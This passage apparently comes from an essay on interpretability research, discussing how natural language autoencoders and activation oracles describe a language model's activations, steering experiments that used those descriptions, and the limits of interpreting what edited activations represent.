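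Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the autoencoder's description mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then avoided "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering succeeded only about half the time. In another test, editing a description of which answers would earn a reward changed the model's choices.

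The researchers interpret the second result as a change in what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited activation could represent a belief, an instruction or a disposition to give certain answers, since changing any of these could have the same effect. The experiment shows that the content of the description affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish what kind of mental or computational state the activation represents.

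Different tools can also describe the same activation differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an activation oracle with a natural language autoencoder and found that only a minority of the concepts in their answers were shared. The answers could still both be right, since "kitchen utensil" and "made of wood" have no concept in common but are both true of the spoon. But some disagreements do come from mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often get the general theme right but invent details, for example by naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty.

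Free text therefore removes the need for a fixed dictionary, but the categories then depend on the question or on how the describing model tends to word things. Researchers could test whether the words match separable categories by changing one property at a time. In a description of the spoon, they could replace "wooden" with "steel" and use the difference to edit the activation. If the model's output then stated that the spoon would not burn but could still stir soup, origin and function would be separable in this case. The rhyme experiment doesn't test this because it changed the animal, its food and the rhyming words at once.
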